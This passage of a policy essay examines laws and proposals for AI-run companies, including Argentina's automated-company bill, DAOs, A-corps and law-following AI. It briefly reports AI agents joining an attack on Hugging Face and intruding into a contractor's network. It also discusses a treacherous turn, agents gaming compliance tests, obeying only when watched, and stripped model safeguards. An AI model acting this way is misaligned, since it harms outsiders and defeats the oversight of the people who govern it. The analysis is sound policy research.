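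Ohio's House Bill 469, which the Republican Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, covers only AI and goes much further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry, own property or serve as a company's director, officer or manager. The people or organisations that own or use a system would be responsible for any harm it causes. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before its session ends this month. Missouri legislators have proposed similar rules, and a proposal to deny AI personhood followed in Kentucky in September 2026.

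### Why a ban on personhood does not prevent control

An algorithmic entity does not need the status that these laws refuse, because the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. North Dakota's definition of a person still includes organisations, so an LLC that followed a program's instructions in everything would remain a person there. If Idaho registered such an LLC, it would grant the AI no legal status.

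A Utah court asked to enforce a contract for an LLC with no human member might decide that doing so would amount to recognising the software as a person, which the state has banned. But that argument is hard to reconcile with a 2023 Utah law that created a legal form for organisations that run on computer code. The bans would be more useful to a judge who already doubted that a zero-member LLC was valid and wanted evidence of what legislators intended.

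Ohio's bill comes closer to the problem because it deals with who runs a company, but it would leave Bayern's construction mostly intact. The software in his LLC holds no office, because the operating agreement only requires the company to follow the software's output. A court could call this a "similar role", a phrase included in the bill to cover disguised managers, but the bill would be harder to apply to a human nominee who held the title and followed the software's output. Ohio would also struggle to apply the rule to a company registered in Delaware, because Delaware law governs that company's management.

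The Ohio bill's liability rule has a similar gap. In Bayern's construction, the founder transfers the software to the LLC, so the LLC owns it. The rule would therefore make the LLC responsible for its own software, a responsibility it already has.

The bans still stop judges from extending personhood to AI one case at a time, and they make clear that software with a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't legally own the coins. Ohio's liability rule would prevent firms from blaming their AI, a more common problem than ownerless companies. Neither the bans nor Ohio's rule affects an AI that acts through a company.

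### Legal forms for blockchain organisations

Other legislatures have created legal forms for organisations that depend on software. In a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), members usually vote with digital tokens, and *smart contracts*, programs stored on a blockchain, carry out the results automatically. Wyoming passed its DAO law in 2021. The Marshall Islands followed in 2022 and was one of the first countries to recognise DAOs, according to *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (Pollio, 2026). DAOs in the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas use an existing legal form, the foundation company.

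Wyoming treats a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) as a kind of LLC. A DAO must have at least one member and a registered agent in the state to receive court papers, even if it declares itself "algorithmically managed", as the original law allowed. Companies can fill both roles. The DAO's smart contracts must be updatable, which guards against a program that nobody can correct, though the members who control the updates may also be companies.

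The Marshall Islands also requires a local agent, and members with 25 percent or more of the voting rights must identify themselves. Founders can avoid the identity check by spreading the votes so that no member reaches 25 percent, as they can with the European ownership registers. This helps explain why Hoel and Aguirre chose the Marshall Islands for their scenario of thousands of machine corporations.

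Both laws are written for groups of people who want to run something together. A DAO usually fits that description, because its tokens are worth having only if someone profits from them or cares about the vote. But neither law requires the group to include a human, and a capable AI agent could hold the tokens through companies and vote.

### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's government wants to replace its 1972 company law. It sent a bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Most of the bill has nothing to do with AI, but one short article on automated companies and eight on DAOs in the executive's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), attracted worldwide attention.

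Article 14 defines an *automated company* as one that conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Any type of company can qualify, but it must state in its articles of association that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its software causes harm, the company pays from its own assets.

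Argentina's proposed article does not make an AI a legal person, so the country could pass it alongside a ban like Idaho's without contradiction. The article also describes how a company operates rather than who directs it, so a firm whose three human directors used AI agents for all the daily work would count as automated.

The DAO provisions are more demanding. The draft defines a DAO as a company organised wholly or partly through a *protocol*, the technical and governance rules that determine how the company works. Keeping records on a blockchain does not make an ordinary company a DAO. The table compares the special rules for the two forms.

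| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | At least one, who can be another company | Members whom the protocol must link to their holdings |
| Human the special rules require | None | At least one legal representative |
| Who pays for harm by the software | The company, from its assets | The DAO, from its assets |
| Founder's liability | No special rule | Unlimited for the costs of setting up, until registration |
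| Disclosure of the software | None | The protocol's blockchain address and digital fingerprint, or an equivalent |

The two forms can overlap, because a DAO that needs no staff would also be an automated company.

A DAO's legal representative must be human and listed in the public register. The representative signs whatever requires a human signature, but is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the articles or the DAO's instructions. A representative who lawfully signed everything the protocol decided would therefore not be liable if the business failed.

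The founder, whom the draft calls the *promoter*, has unlimited liability until the DAO is registered. Suppose a promoter borrows $50,000 to pay programmers and lawyers. The lender can pursue the promoter for the full amount until registration, which moves the debt to the DAO and releases the promoter. If the DAO defrauds its customers a month later, this rule gives them no claim against the promoter.

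Anti-money-laundering rules add a more lasting duty. Some businesses, such as those that deal in cryptocurrency, may have to register with Argentina's Financial Information Unit. A DAO that must register has to appoint one of its human representatives as compliance officer. It must also be able to identify its beneficial owners when the authorities ask, and it can lose its registration if its protocol lets unidentified people buy in.

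### How the text compares with Milei's description

Argentine President Javier Milei has promoted the bill as a law for "non-human corporations". Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, writes that under the plan, AI agents or robots would run entities that can sign contracts and hold assets, with or without human shareholders. She also points out that the draft depends on humans more than Milei's pitch suggests.

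This is right about the DAO, but two details need correcting. The line under the headline mentions a company with no shareholders, whereas the draft makes only human shareholders optional. Article 1 says that "one or more persons" set up and contribute to a company, so one with no shareholders would not fit the definition. Stanciuc also describes the promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, as a human. The draft requires only a "person", and it specifies a human person where it requires one, as it does for the legal representative.

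Milei's description is more accurate for the automated company. Article 14 requires no human in any role, and a single-member company can be the sole member of another. The draft's simplified share company looks especially convenient. Its owners decide how to organise its management and can waive some of the managers' duties to the company, and a registry must complete the registration within 24 hours. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original text did not require a responsible human. The government later offered to add that requirement, which it would hardly have done if the draft had already contained it.

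Two provisions make it harder for a founder to avoid liability by disappearing. The draft bans people from acting as a front for a hidden owner and gives those who do so unlimited liability. A court can also disregard a company's separate status if someone uses it to break the law or defeat other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud. The court can then hold liable the members, the controllers, or whoever in bad faith made the misuse possible. The last category might include a founder who had already left. But if only software and other companies remained, the court would find nobody else with money to pay a claim.

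### The debate in Argentina

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, presented the bill to a Senate committee on 24 June. He argued that a country that wants to lead had to bring the new technologies into its law, and that doing so would attract innovative companies, according to Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that Sturzenegger also said there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe.

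Sebastián Heredia Querro, a technology entrepreneur, gave the investment argument more substance in August. Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* reports that he told the committee Argentine founders go abroad because Delaware's laws suit modern business better. This charter competition argument is a good one for fast registration and flexible shares, which make up much of the bill. It gives little support to companies without humans, because a founder who leaves for Delaware is a human who wants to own a company.

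Sturzenegger may well be right about safety in everyday business, because software that sells online subscriptions does not necessarily make more mistakes than human staff would. His critics were more concerned with what happens after a mistake.

Senator Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-president, said that if the AI companies caused harm, "there would be nobody to answer" for it (La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026)). Article 14 makes the company liable with its assets, so this is not literally true. But the article requires no insurance and no minimum sum for victims, so an automated company could easily have too few assets to pay a judgment.

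The lawyer Pablo Serdán, whom Pollio interviewed, made the same complaint and added two more. The first, about limited assets, is fair but applies to every company with limited liability. The second was that nobody could go to prison or lose the right to run a company, because Argentine criminal law punishes the individuals responsible rather than the company. Argentina did make companies criminally liable for bribery and some related offences in 2017, but he is right about most other crimes.

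His remaining objection was that the bill bars scrutiny of a company's code without a court order. This protection, in the section on DAOs, limits what regulators can inspect. Victims usually need a court's help to see a defendant's internal records anyway, so the rule matters more for preventing harm. An official who suspected a protocol of cheating people might have to persuade a judge before looking at its code.

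Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the agency that registers companies in Buenos Aires, answered this kind of criticism by telling senators that the bill leaves civil and criminal liability unchanged. Critics could accept that and still object, because the existing criminal rules punish the managers who took part in an offence and so apply to no one if no manager is human.

This is also the main point of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning about corporations with no human behind them. Milei replied that judges cannot jail ordinary companies either, but judges can jail the people who run them. Harari's concern applies much more strongly to the automated company than to the DAO, which would have a named human whom prosecutors could question, though that person might know very little if the job consisted of signing documents.

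Some opponents thought the AI provisions made an existing problem worse. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, told the committee that the whole bill would turn companies into a trap and free business owners from responsibility. Matías Álvarez, the head of the Financial Information Unit, defended the bill, saying it would keep and strengthen the controls on money laundering. The draft supports his claim for DAOs, but Article 14 adds no money-laundering controls for automated companies, which would be subject only to the general law.

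### The government's retreat

On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them after all. She spoke of "physical" people who would answer for the company. But she said the management body should include at least one legal person with enough expertise to control automated systems, and a legal person can be a company. iProfesional and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) both report that either a human or a legal person would meet the requirement.

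Whether the change would work depends on whether the responsible party must be human. If so, the automated company becomes roughly what the DAO already is, a software business with at least one named person attached. If another company is enough, two automated companies controlled by one program could appoint each other, like LoPucki's pair of Delaware corporations. The expertise requirement would prevent this only if someone checked who had the expertise.

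The draft forbids registry officials, who would be the obvious people to check applications, to add conditions beyond those in the law. Provinces run most of Argentina's registries and have objected to parts of the bill for their own reasons. Bensusán wants to protect provincial powers, and the Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14* calls on the province's national senators to protect them too. If they succeed, registries might keep more freedom to question suspicious applications, though probably more in some provinces than in others.

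At the end of August the government was still negotiating changes to win votes in the Senate, according to Beraza (2026), in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*. The full Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September, and no report of a vote had appeared by early December 2026. On that evidence, the bill is still a proposal and the amendment has no final text. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also cover automated companies and DAOs, and its title includes the phrase "human responsibility".

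### Lifespan, place, punishment and identity

The American bans put no limit on how long a company can last. Wyoming dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, which removes abandoned organisations but not active ones. Argentina's draft requires most companies to state a fixed term in their articles, as New York did for manufacturers in 1811. However, Argentine companies' articles can provide for automatic renewal, so a company with a 20-year term could last for centuries without anyone deciding to renew it.

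Argentine DAOs would have an unusual weakness because their legal existence would depend partly on their software. A DAO would have to dissolve if its main protocol could never run again, or if it permanently lost access to the protocol through no fault of its members. But it could replace its protocol before the old one failed, as long as it registered the change within 30 days.

A jurisdiction that acts alone has limited reach. An Idaho ban does not affect what Wyoming registers. Wyoming will not authorise DAOs from elsewhere to do business under its DAO law, but an algorithmic entity could apply as an ordinary foreign LLC. Argentina's draft would let a company have an electronic address instead of an office if it names the judicial district whose courts it accepts. Notices sent to that address would bind the company. A victim would therefore know where to sue, and the claim could not fail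 merely because nobody was at an office to receive notice. However, the victim would not know where the company's money was, and the draft does not require the company to keep any in Argentina. Owners could also choose foreign law and private arbitration for disputes within the company.

Argentina's draft contains a stronger punishment than the debate suggested. If crime becomes a company's main and continuing business, a court must dissolve it. Whatever remains after creditors are paid goes to the state for schools, and the members and managers become liable for the debts and the damage. An entity built for fraud could lose all the assets it had not moved out of reach. The personal liability would deter human owners, but it adds little when the only member is a company with no assets. The rule also requires continuing crime, so it would not apply to a mostly honest business that committed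 one large fraud.

The draft helps most with identification. Customers, landlords and banks would see "Automatizada" in a company's name, know they were dealing with software, and could ask for a deposit or a human guarantor. None of the American bans gives them that information. A free public register would hold each company's articles, and DAOs would have to link every holding to an identified member.

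The label works only if companies apply it to themselves. Article 14 sets no specific penalty for omitting it, and an unlabeled automated company would look like any other small firm with few staff. Honest businesses would probably comply, and might have to pay higher deposits as a result, but fraudulent entities would have a strong incentive to omit the label.

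## Registries, human owners and law-following AI

A label that companies apply to themselves is about the weakest remedy anyone has proposed. LoPucki thought that controlling algorithmic entities would take four much larger changes in the law:

1. Governments would regulate advanced AI directly, requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them.
2. Software could not lawfully control a company.
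3. Every company would disclose its beneficial owners.
4. Countries would automate their cooperation so that investigators could trace money across borders in real time.

The ban on software control depends on disclosure, since a registry cannot refuse an algorithmic entity it does not recognise. LoPucki also wanted governments to check owners' identity documents with the issuers, and then consider whether the named owner was plausible. That second check would catch a student listed as the owner of 400 trading companies, but probably not a nominee fronting for only one.

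LoPucki doubted that any of these changes would happen in time. States that sell company registrations would lose customers, and limits on programming could weaken software-controlled weapons. Algorithmic entities that were already rich could fund campaigns against the changes. He concluded that if governments did not act before such entities became powerful, governments probably never could.

LoPucki was half right about disclosure. Congress passed the ownership disclosure law he thought hopeless, but the Treasury then exempted almost every company it covered. He also assumed that governments would have to repair company law, which would mean changing thousands of statutes in competing jurisdictions. But the government of a large market can set conditions for doing business there, wherever a company is registered.

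Arbel and colleagues build on that possibility and propose the opposite of LoPucki's ban. They would eventually require AI agents to act through companies, because a company can be sued and fined.

### How an A-corp works

Identifiable humans would own the proposed A-corp, and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A sale of the A-corp would take effect only once the new owner was on the public record, as with land.

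A court may have to decide whether an employee of an ordinary company had authority to sign a contract. That question makes little sense for many AI agents that copy themselves and disappear, so Arbel and colleagues use a digital certificate instead. The A-corp has a private key, a secret number that produces signatures, and a public key that lets anyone check a signature without being able to forge one. The owner gives the private key to a managing AI. Anything the manager signs counts as an act of the A-corp, and nothing without a valid signature has legal effect on it.

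The manager can also issue *tokens*, which carry narrower permissions and can expire. In an A-corp that runs a home network, one agent's token might let it inspect the settings but not change them. Another agent might be allowed to compare paid services but not buy them, and a third to spend up to $100. An outside model called in for advice would get read-only permission.

A public registry would record each A-corp's identifying number, owners and public keys, and could list what each agent may do. For example, an agent might be allowed to commit its A-corp to up to $10,000 in one market until the end of the month. If the agent ordered $8,000 of goods there, the seller's software would check its signature and limit in a fraction of a second and accept the order. The software would reject an order for $12,000. Web browsers already make a similar check whenever they connect securely to a site.

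Arbel and colleagues are less clear about how public the owner's name would be. They compare the ownership record to a land register, which anyone can read, but also to a credit card, where the shop learns only that the card is valid and the bank withholds the customer's name unless an investigator asks for it.

An A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that a junior agent had exceeded its instructions. This rule gives the manager a strong reason to issue narrow tokens, but it is harsh on an A-corp if a thief copies its private key. The thief could spend the A-corp's money and commit crimes in its name until somebody revoked the key.

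Owners would have limited liability by default. Arbel and colleagues want courts to pierce the corporate veil readily if an owner gives the A-corp too little money, mixes its assets with their own or uses it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered a harm, or carelessly built the system that caused it, would be liable anyway. If these rules proved too weak, legislatures could make owners pay in full for the harm an A-corp causes.

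### Making A-corps compulsory

Many businesses would demand a certificate even if no law required it, because they want someone to sue if a deal goes wrong. Arbel and colleagues think relying on this would leave too many gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with the AI. Fake credentials would fool some people, buyers of illegal goods prefer not to know who is selling, and some firms would skip the check because it is a nuisance.

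They therefore want the law to require any AI agent that takes economically significant actions to present a certificate, and to require businesses to verify it or share liability for any harm. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance, health care and driving.

This is also their answer to LoPucki's fear that entities would move to lax jurisdictions. An algorithmic entity could register anywhere, but without a recognised certificate it could not lawfully sell to Americans or rent computing power from an American provider. Countries could later recognise one another's A-corps, as they already do with ordinary companies.

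Agents that conceal what they are could avoid the duty, and this gap matters more than flight. Arbel and colleagues would impose no new checks on people who act for themselves, so an agent that passed for a human customer online would need no certificate. An agent hidden behind an ordinary LLC with a nominee would not need one either, unless the other party realised that software was making the decisions. The registry would work well for owners who wanted to use AI openly. Businesses would need a way to tell humans from software to catch the rest, and a market in borrowed human identities would follow.

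### Why an AI would guard the key

The registry connects an A-corp to a human, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They also claim that A-corps would solve the harder problem of thick identity, working out which AI systems count as one offender. Their argument starts from the *resource constraint thesis*, which holds that an agent with any goal needs money, legal permissions and above all computing power, without which it cannot run.

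Suppose an A-corp holds these resources and a managing AI holds the key. If the manager gives full control to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend everything on its own projects. The signatures would be valid, so no court would help. A sensible manager would give full control only to systems it was confident had the same goals.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. It is hard to tell, perhaps even for the copies themselves, whether they are allies or rivals. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it can let the Copenhagen copy research taxi prices, then let it book a taxi, and give it more permissions as trust grows. The Copenhagen copy may accept these terms because it has no resources of its own.

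Some managers would misjudge their partners, and their A-corps would waste money, fail to pay for computing and close. Better-run A-corps would survive, and in the long run a group with shared goals would control each one. A fine would then fall on exactly the systems that could have prevented the harm, without the court having to count them.

The argument explains why AI systems with different goals would separate, but not why systems with the same goal would stay together. A manager that expected lawsuits could still split its money among ten A-corps. Arbel and colleagues reply that each registration costs money, and that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But human-run firms already split up to limit liability. The better reply is that each A-corp must name its owner, so ten with the same owner would be easy to find unless each named a different nominee.

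The process would also be slow, and some of the failures would harm outsiders. Present-day agents are not careful guardians. The agents that attacked Hugging Face readily helped strangers, although owning property might have made them more cautious.

### One harmful act, step by step

In Arbel and colleagues' story, AI agents improve a slow home connection by using a defence contractor's network without permission. The story shows what the A-corp would change. Suppose the contractor spends $60,000 on repairs and the household's A-corp has $20,000.

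1. The FBI traces the intrusion to the house. It cannot start from a certificate, because the contractor's equipment asked only for a default password.
2. The household's A-corp has a signed record of every change to the network settings. One entry shows the token that authorised the connection.
3. Investigators follow the token back to the manager that issued it, and the registry gives them the owner's name.
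4. The contractor sues the A-corp, wins $60,000 and collects $20,000. The manager loses the money it needed for computing, and the A-corp probably closes.
5. The householder owes the other $40,000 only if a court finds carelessness or decides that $20,000 was too little for the risks the A-corp took. Someone who merely tapped "Yes" on a phone may owe nothing.

This is a large improvement on the original story, in which nobody could say who ran the agent that approved the connection. But the contractor still loses $40,000, and the deterrent is only as large as the A-corp's assets. If the token had come from the outside mapping service's A-corp, investigators would identify that A-corp's owner instead. If the agent had used no certificate at all, they would know that somebody had broken the registration law but might not find out who.

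### Feelings and deception

Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine can deter an AI agent that feels neither fear nor pain. They define goals only by behaviour: an agent has a goal if it acts in complicated ways that tend to bring about a particular result, and it will avoid a fine that would get in the way. This answers the objection that deterrence requires feelings, but there is still doubt about how steadily current agents pursue their goals.

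A more worrying possibility is that an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so, which AI safety researchers call a *treacherous turn*. An A-corp might make this easier by letting the AI build up wealth legally.

Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with bad goals would seek resources anyway, and that the state can see and confiscate resources held in an A-corp. They also argue that lawful trade would give such an AI more to lose by going rogue. Other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would have reason to help defend it, and the tools they developed to monitor their own agents could help regulators monitor A-corps.

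The point about visibility is the strongest of these, but it holds only for assets. A registry can show that an A-corp has $50 million, but the A-corp's clean record will look the same whether its manager is honest or waiting to break the law. Confiscation has to happen before the manager breaks the law, when there is no offence to justify it. Most of the agents on the message board joined the Hugging Face attack instead of opposing it, which is discouraging for the idea that other AI systems would defend the legal order. It is not a fair test, though, because those agents had no stake in that order.

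The human owner also complicates the promise of reward. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's can take the A-corp's money as dividends and close the company. An AI that expected this would have less reason to build up wealth openly.

### A human-controlled holding company

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing 2026) uses existing company law instead of a new legal form. An AI system runs the daily business of an operating company. A holding company owns that company and serves as its director, and one human with legal duties controls the holding company. The human can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. In Bayern's construction, by contrast, the founder gives up that power.

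The operating company's articles would ban work on weapons and anything that violates human rights. They would also require secure logs of important decisions, quarterly public reports and an annual outside audit. A crime, a serious security breach or a systematic departure from the company's purpose would immediately suspend the AI's authority, and the holding company would take over. Persistent losses or several well-supported complaints would lead to a review. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus, where one company can be another's director.

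Brensing considers the objection that this only shifts responsibility, because a human behind two companies is harder to reach than a human behind one. He replies that victims would have a clear first defendant in the operating company, and that a court could pierce the veil to reach those behind it if someone had used the structure to avoid legal duties. But victims of any company already have a defendant and the same chance to pierce the veil. The holding company bears "ultimate" liability only up to what it owns, and the design doesn't require it to own much.

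The main addition is the human with the veto, whom a court can order to stop the software. If that person dies, the heirs inherit the shares and the veto. The safeguard fails if the human never reads the logs or cannot understand them in time. To protect cooperation between people and AI, Brensing also wants an arbitrary shutdown to damage the human's reputation and expose them to legal claims. That would make a cautious person slower to shut the software down in doubtful cases, when the veto is most useful.

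### Arresting software like a ship

The A-corp and the holding company both require a human who is present and willing. Leibo and colleagues doubt that the law can rely on there being such a person. The owner may be dead or hidden, and even a known owner may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the software did.

They borrow a remedy from maritime law. If a ship damages a harbour and its owner is a shell company abroad, the port's court can arrest the ship. Unless the owner appears and pays, the court sells the ship or its cargo and gives the money to the victim. They suggest a court could likewise treat an ownerless AI as a defendant, take its money and "arrest" its core software.

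*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* disputes that maritime law treats a ship as a person. An action against a thing lets a court decide who may have it when the owners are absent or unknown. For example, nobody thought the casks had broken the law in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1828. On this reading, the precedent gives courts power over property but doesn't show that the property can bear duties.

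The disagreement matters less to victims than a physical difference between ships and software. A ship is valuable, hard to copy, and can be held in port by a court. Software can leave a copy abroad, and a copy of a downloadable model is worth nothing at auction. A court could usefully seize the software's money, rented servers or accounts. If the software runs an LLC, the LLC can already be sued without a new legal theory. The comparison with ships helps most when software holds a cryptocurrency wallet without a company, provided someone can find the key.

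Leibo and colleagues suggest a second thing a court could take from an AI agent, a registered title that it would need to do business. If a court revoked the title, banks, other registered agents and the few companies that develop leading models could refuse to serve the agent. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. Unlike an outlaw, an agent can copy itself and apply for a new title under another name, so revocation works only if the registry can recognise the copy.

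### Identifiers

That problem has led researchers to propose identifiers for AI agents, whether or not the agents have a company. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information that anyone dealing with the instance could look up. That information could identify the human principal or include a record of earlier incidents.

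Leibo and colleagues describe two kinds of registry. One gives each agent a permanent identifier so that penalties follow the agent that caused the harm. The other admits an agent only if a supervisor and an organisation vouch for it, both of which also suffer if it misbehaves. The vouching system is harder to evade, since a new copy of a banned agent would have to find someone willing to take the risk. But it would fail if the supervisors were copies of the same program, and it could punish businesses that had no real chance to prevent the harm.

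Either registry would create demand for human identities. Leibo and colleagues warn that poor people might sell their credentials to AI systems that would use them to avoid sanctions, and suggest making credentials impossible to transfer. This would stop people from selling a digital key outright, but they could still keep the key and use it whenever the software pays them to.

An identifier has no money, so it cannot compensate anyone. It is most useful in combination with a rule that does supply money.

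### Deposits and insurance

Roman slave owners could give a slave a fund called a *peculium* to trade with, and the owner's liability for the business was limited to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version in which an AI agent must have registered capital or insurance before it can operate.

Capital and insurance serve different purposes. A deposit that a court can seize deters the entity from offending, because the entity would lose the money. If the authorities catch half of all offences, a $50,000 deposit deters offences that would earn less than $25,000. If every company needs its own deposit, an entity that splits into ten must put up ten deposits, which makes splitting much less attractive. But few small businesses could afford a deposit large enough to deter serious crime.

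Insurance makes larger payments affordable but weakens the deterrent, since the insurer pays. Premiums can restore some of that deterrent. If a company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, a fair annual premium is $10,000, about as much as a small AI-run online business would spend on everything else. An insurer that could recognise safer software would charge less to insure companies that use it.

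Experience with computer security suggests that insurers may not manage this. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that cybersecurity insurance does not seem to have led firms to adopt better security, and that it is unclear whether insurers will gather the data to do better with AI. Insurance policies also commonly exclude deliberate crime. A public compensation fund could pay the victims but would not deter anyone.

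### AI designed to obey the law

All these designs are meant to influence the software from outside. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the software as well. A *law-following AI* is an agent that refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones, unlike what the paper calls an "AI henchman", which does whatever its human principal wants.

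O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those it imposes on people. The law would also require developers, at least for high-stakes uses such as government, to design agents with a strong motivation to fulfil those duties. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases, so programmers would not have to translate each rule into code, as older proposals of this kind assumed.

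*Law-Following AI* uses government as its central case because liability is weakest there. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, and an AI official would not fear prison or disgrace. An algorithmic entity in LoPucki's strict sense poses much the same problem. A fine may not deter it from a profitable fraud, but an agent firmly disposed to obey the law would refuse to commit the fraud anyway. Law-following design is therefore the only proposal here that still works when the entity is judgment-proof.

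The 2026 workshop report gives several reasons for designing AI to follow the law rather than training it to follow moral principles. Elected legislatures make laws, whereas nobody elected the people who would choose the moral principles. Laws come from a known set of sources and are usually more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disputes about them.

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose these duties without making the AI a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this approach with a category in Spanish law for entities that lack legal personality, and finds it legally workable. She has doubts about the technical side, because research on AI alignment gives little assurance that a disposition to obey the law will last. The model may obey only when there are signs that someone will check, or the disposition may not carry over to its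 next version.

A founder who wants an entity for crime can also get around law-following design more simply, by downloading a model and removing its restraints. Arbel and colleagues cite a copy of a downloadable OpenAI model from which users had stripped most of the safeguards. Law-following design would therefore help most with entities that careless or well-meaning founders create.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay combined the two approaches in a 2023 *Science* article on *interspecific law*, their term for a legal system that covers both humans and AI agents. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* summarises their case for placing AI agents inside legal entities that must obey human law. Developers would train the agents on the letter and the spirit of the law, and language models would monitor and reward them. Gervais and Nay thought the alternative of halting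 AI development was unlikely because too much money was at stake.

A legal entity makes an agent easier to track, as they argue. But every company already has to obey the law, and putting software inside one does not make the software more likely to comply. Compliance depends on how the software is trained and monitored. The monitor may also share the agent's weaknesses. For example, the AI chief executive of Anthropic's office shop approved the lenient treatment it was supposed to prevent.

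### How well current agents obey

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents break EU law when a user makes an innocent request. It covers 600 kinds of request in six areas of law, and the researchers examine how agents use their software tools rather than what they say about the law. Giving agents the text of the relevant regulation helped, but some still broke it. The benchmark covers only single actions, and the models tested are more than a year old.

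More recent work tests agents whose tasks conflict with rules. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents doing commercial work tend to put the task ahead of US copyright law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test for groups of agents in which completing the task requires breaking a rule. The test examines every step, because an agent can produce a lawful-looking result by unlawful means.

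These tests measure mistakes as well as disobedience, and an agent that doesn't know a rule needs a different remedy from one that ignores it. None of the tests compares agents with human employees under the same pressure, though humans break copyright law too. Kolt notes that agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving what it was meant to measure. If regulators used such tests to license AI systems, an agent that recognised the test could obey the law only until it was licensed.

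### When the law is unclear or open to influence

Much of what a business does is neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. A law-following AI could estimate how a court would rule, but someone must decide how much risk it may take. Suppose an agent accepts any plan that it thinks a court would probably allow. If it makes 1,000 decisions that each have a 70 percent chance of being lawful, it will break the law about 300 times. If it refuses every plan with more than a 1 percent risk of being unlawful, it will turn down much harmless business. The limit should presumably be stricter for plans that might poison a river than for the wording of an advertisement.

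People at the 2025 workshop also asked whether perfect obedience to the law is desirable. Drivers object to automatic enforcement even of speed limits they support, and legislators may have passed some rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively. Many laws require only "reasonable" care, which models judge better than one might expect. In a study described in O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report, models, like human jurors, gave more weight to whether a precaution was common than to its cost, although most legal scholars think cost should count for more.

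Obeying the law is harder to define when a company operates across borders. An American court may order a company to hand over customer records that EU data protection law forbids it to send, so the company cannot obey both. A human-run firm would ask its lawyers and perhaps negotiate with both authorities, and an AI agent could do the same if it were designed to stop and ask.

The choice of law also matters where there is no direct conflict. If an agent must obey only the law of the place where its company is registered, it can choose its duties by registering the company elsewhere. If it must obey the law wherever its actions have effects, registering elsewhere doesn't change its duties, but an agent running a small online shop would have to follow the law of every country where it has customers and enforce the laws of repressive governments.

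An agent can obey every law and still change what the law requires. Lobbying is legal, and so is exploiting a loophole until someone closes it. In Brensing's pilot, a mild example, the articles would commit half of the operating company's net profits to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance, including possible legal recognition for AI. The company would then be lawfully funding efforts to improve the legal position of software like the system that runs it.

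Developers could train agents to follow the purpose of a law as well as its words, which would keep them from using some loopholes. But the agents would then have to decide what the legislature meant, which would give considerable power to software that thousands of companies use. A legislature could instead bar companies that no human controls from lobbying or funding campaigns, though American courts might strike this down as a limit on corporate speech.

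### The designs against the four facts

The table sets each design against the facts about people that legal restraint relies on.

| Design | People die | People are somewhere | People can suffer punishment | People can be told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on software control, with owner disclosure | No limit on a company's life | Helps if countries trace money together | Keeps a human in charge whom a court can punish | Names an owner, who may be a nominee |
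| A-corp | Can last indefinitely | Large markets can demand a certificate | Loses its assets, and sometimes the owner's | Strong for registered agents, weak for hidden ones |
| Human-controlled holding company | Heirs inherit the power to close it | The human can be within a court's reach | A court can punish the human | Names one human |
| Arrest, as with a ship | Works after the owner's death | Reaches only assets within the territory | Takes money or the title to operate | Fails if a copy can register again |
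| Agent identifiers | No effect | Work wherever others check them | Allow others to refuse service | Their main purpose |
| Compulsory deposit | No effect | Keeps money within reach | Deters up to its value | Makes splitting expensive |
| Compulsory insurance | No effect | Pays victims if the insurer is within reach | Weak, except through premiums | Insurers may ask who is in control |
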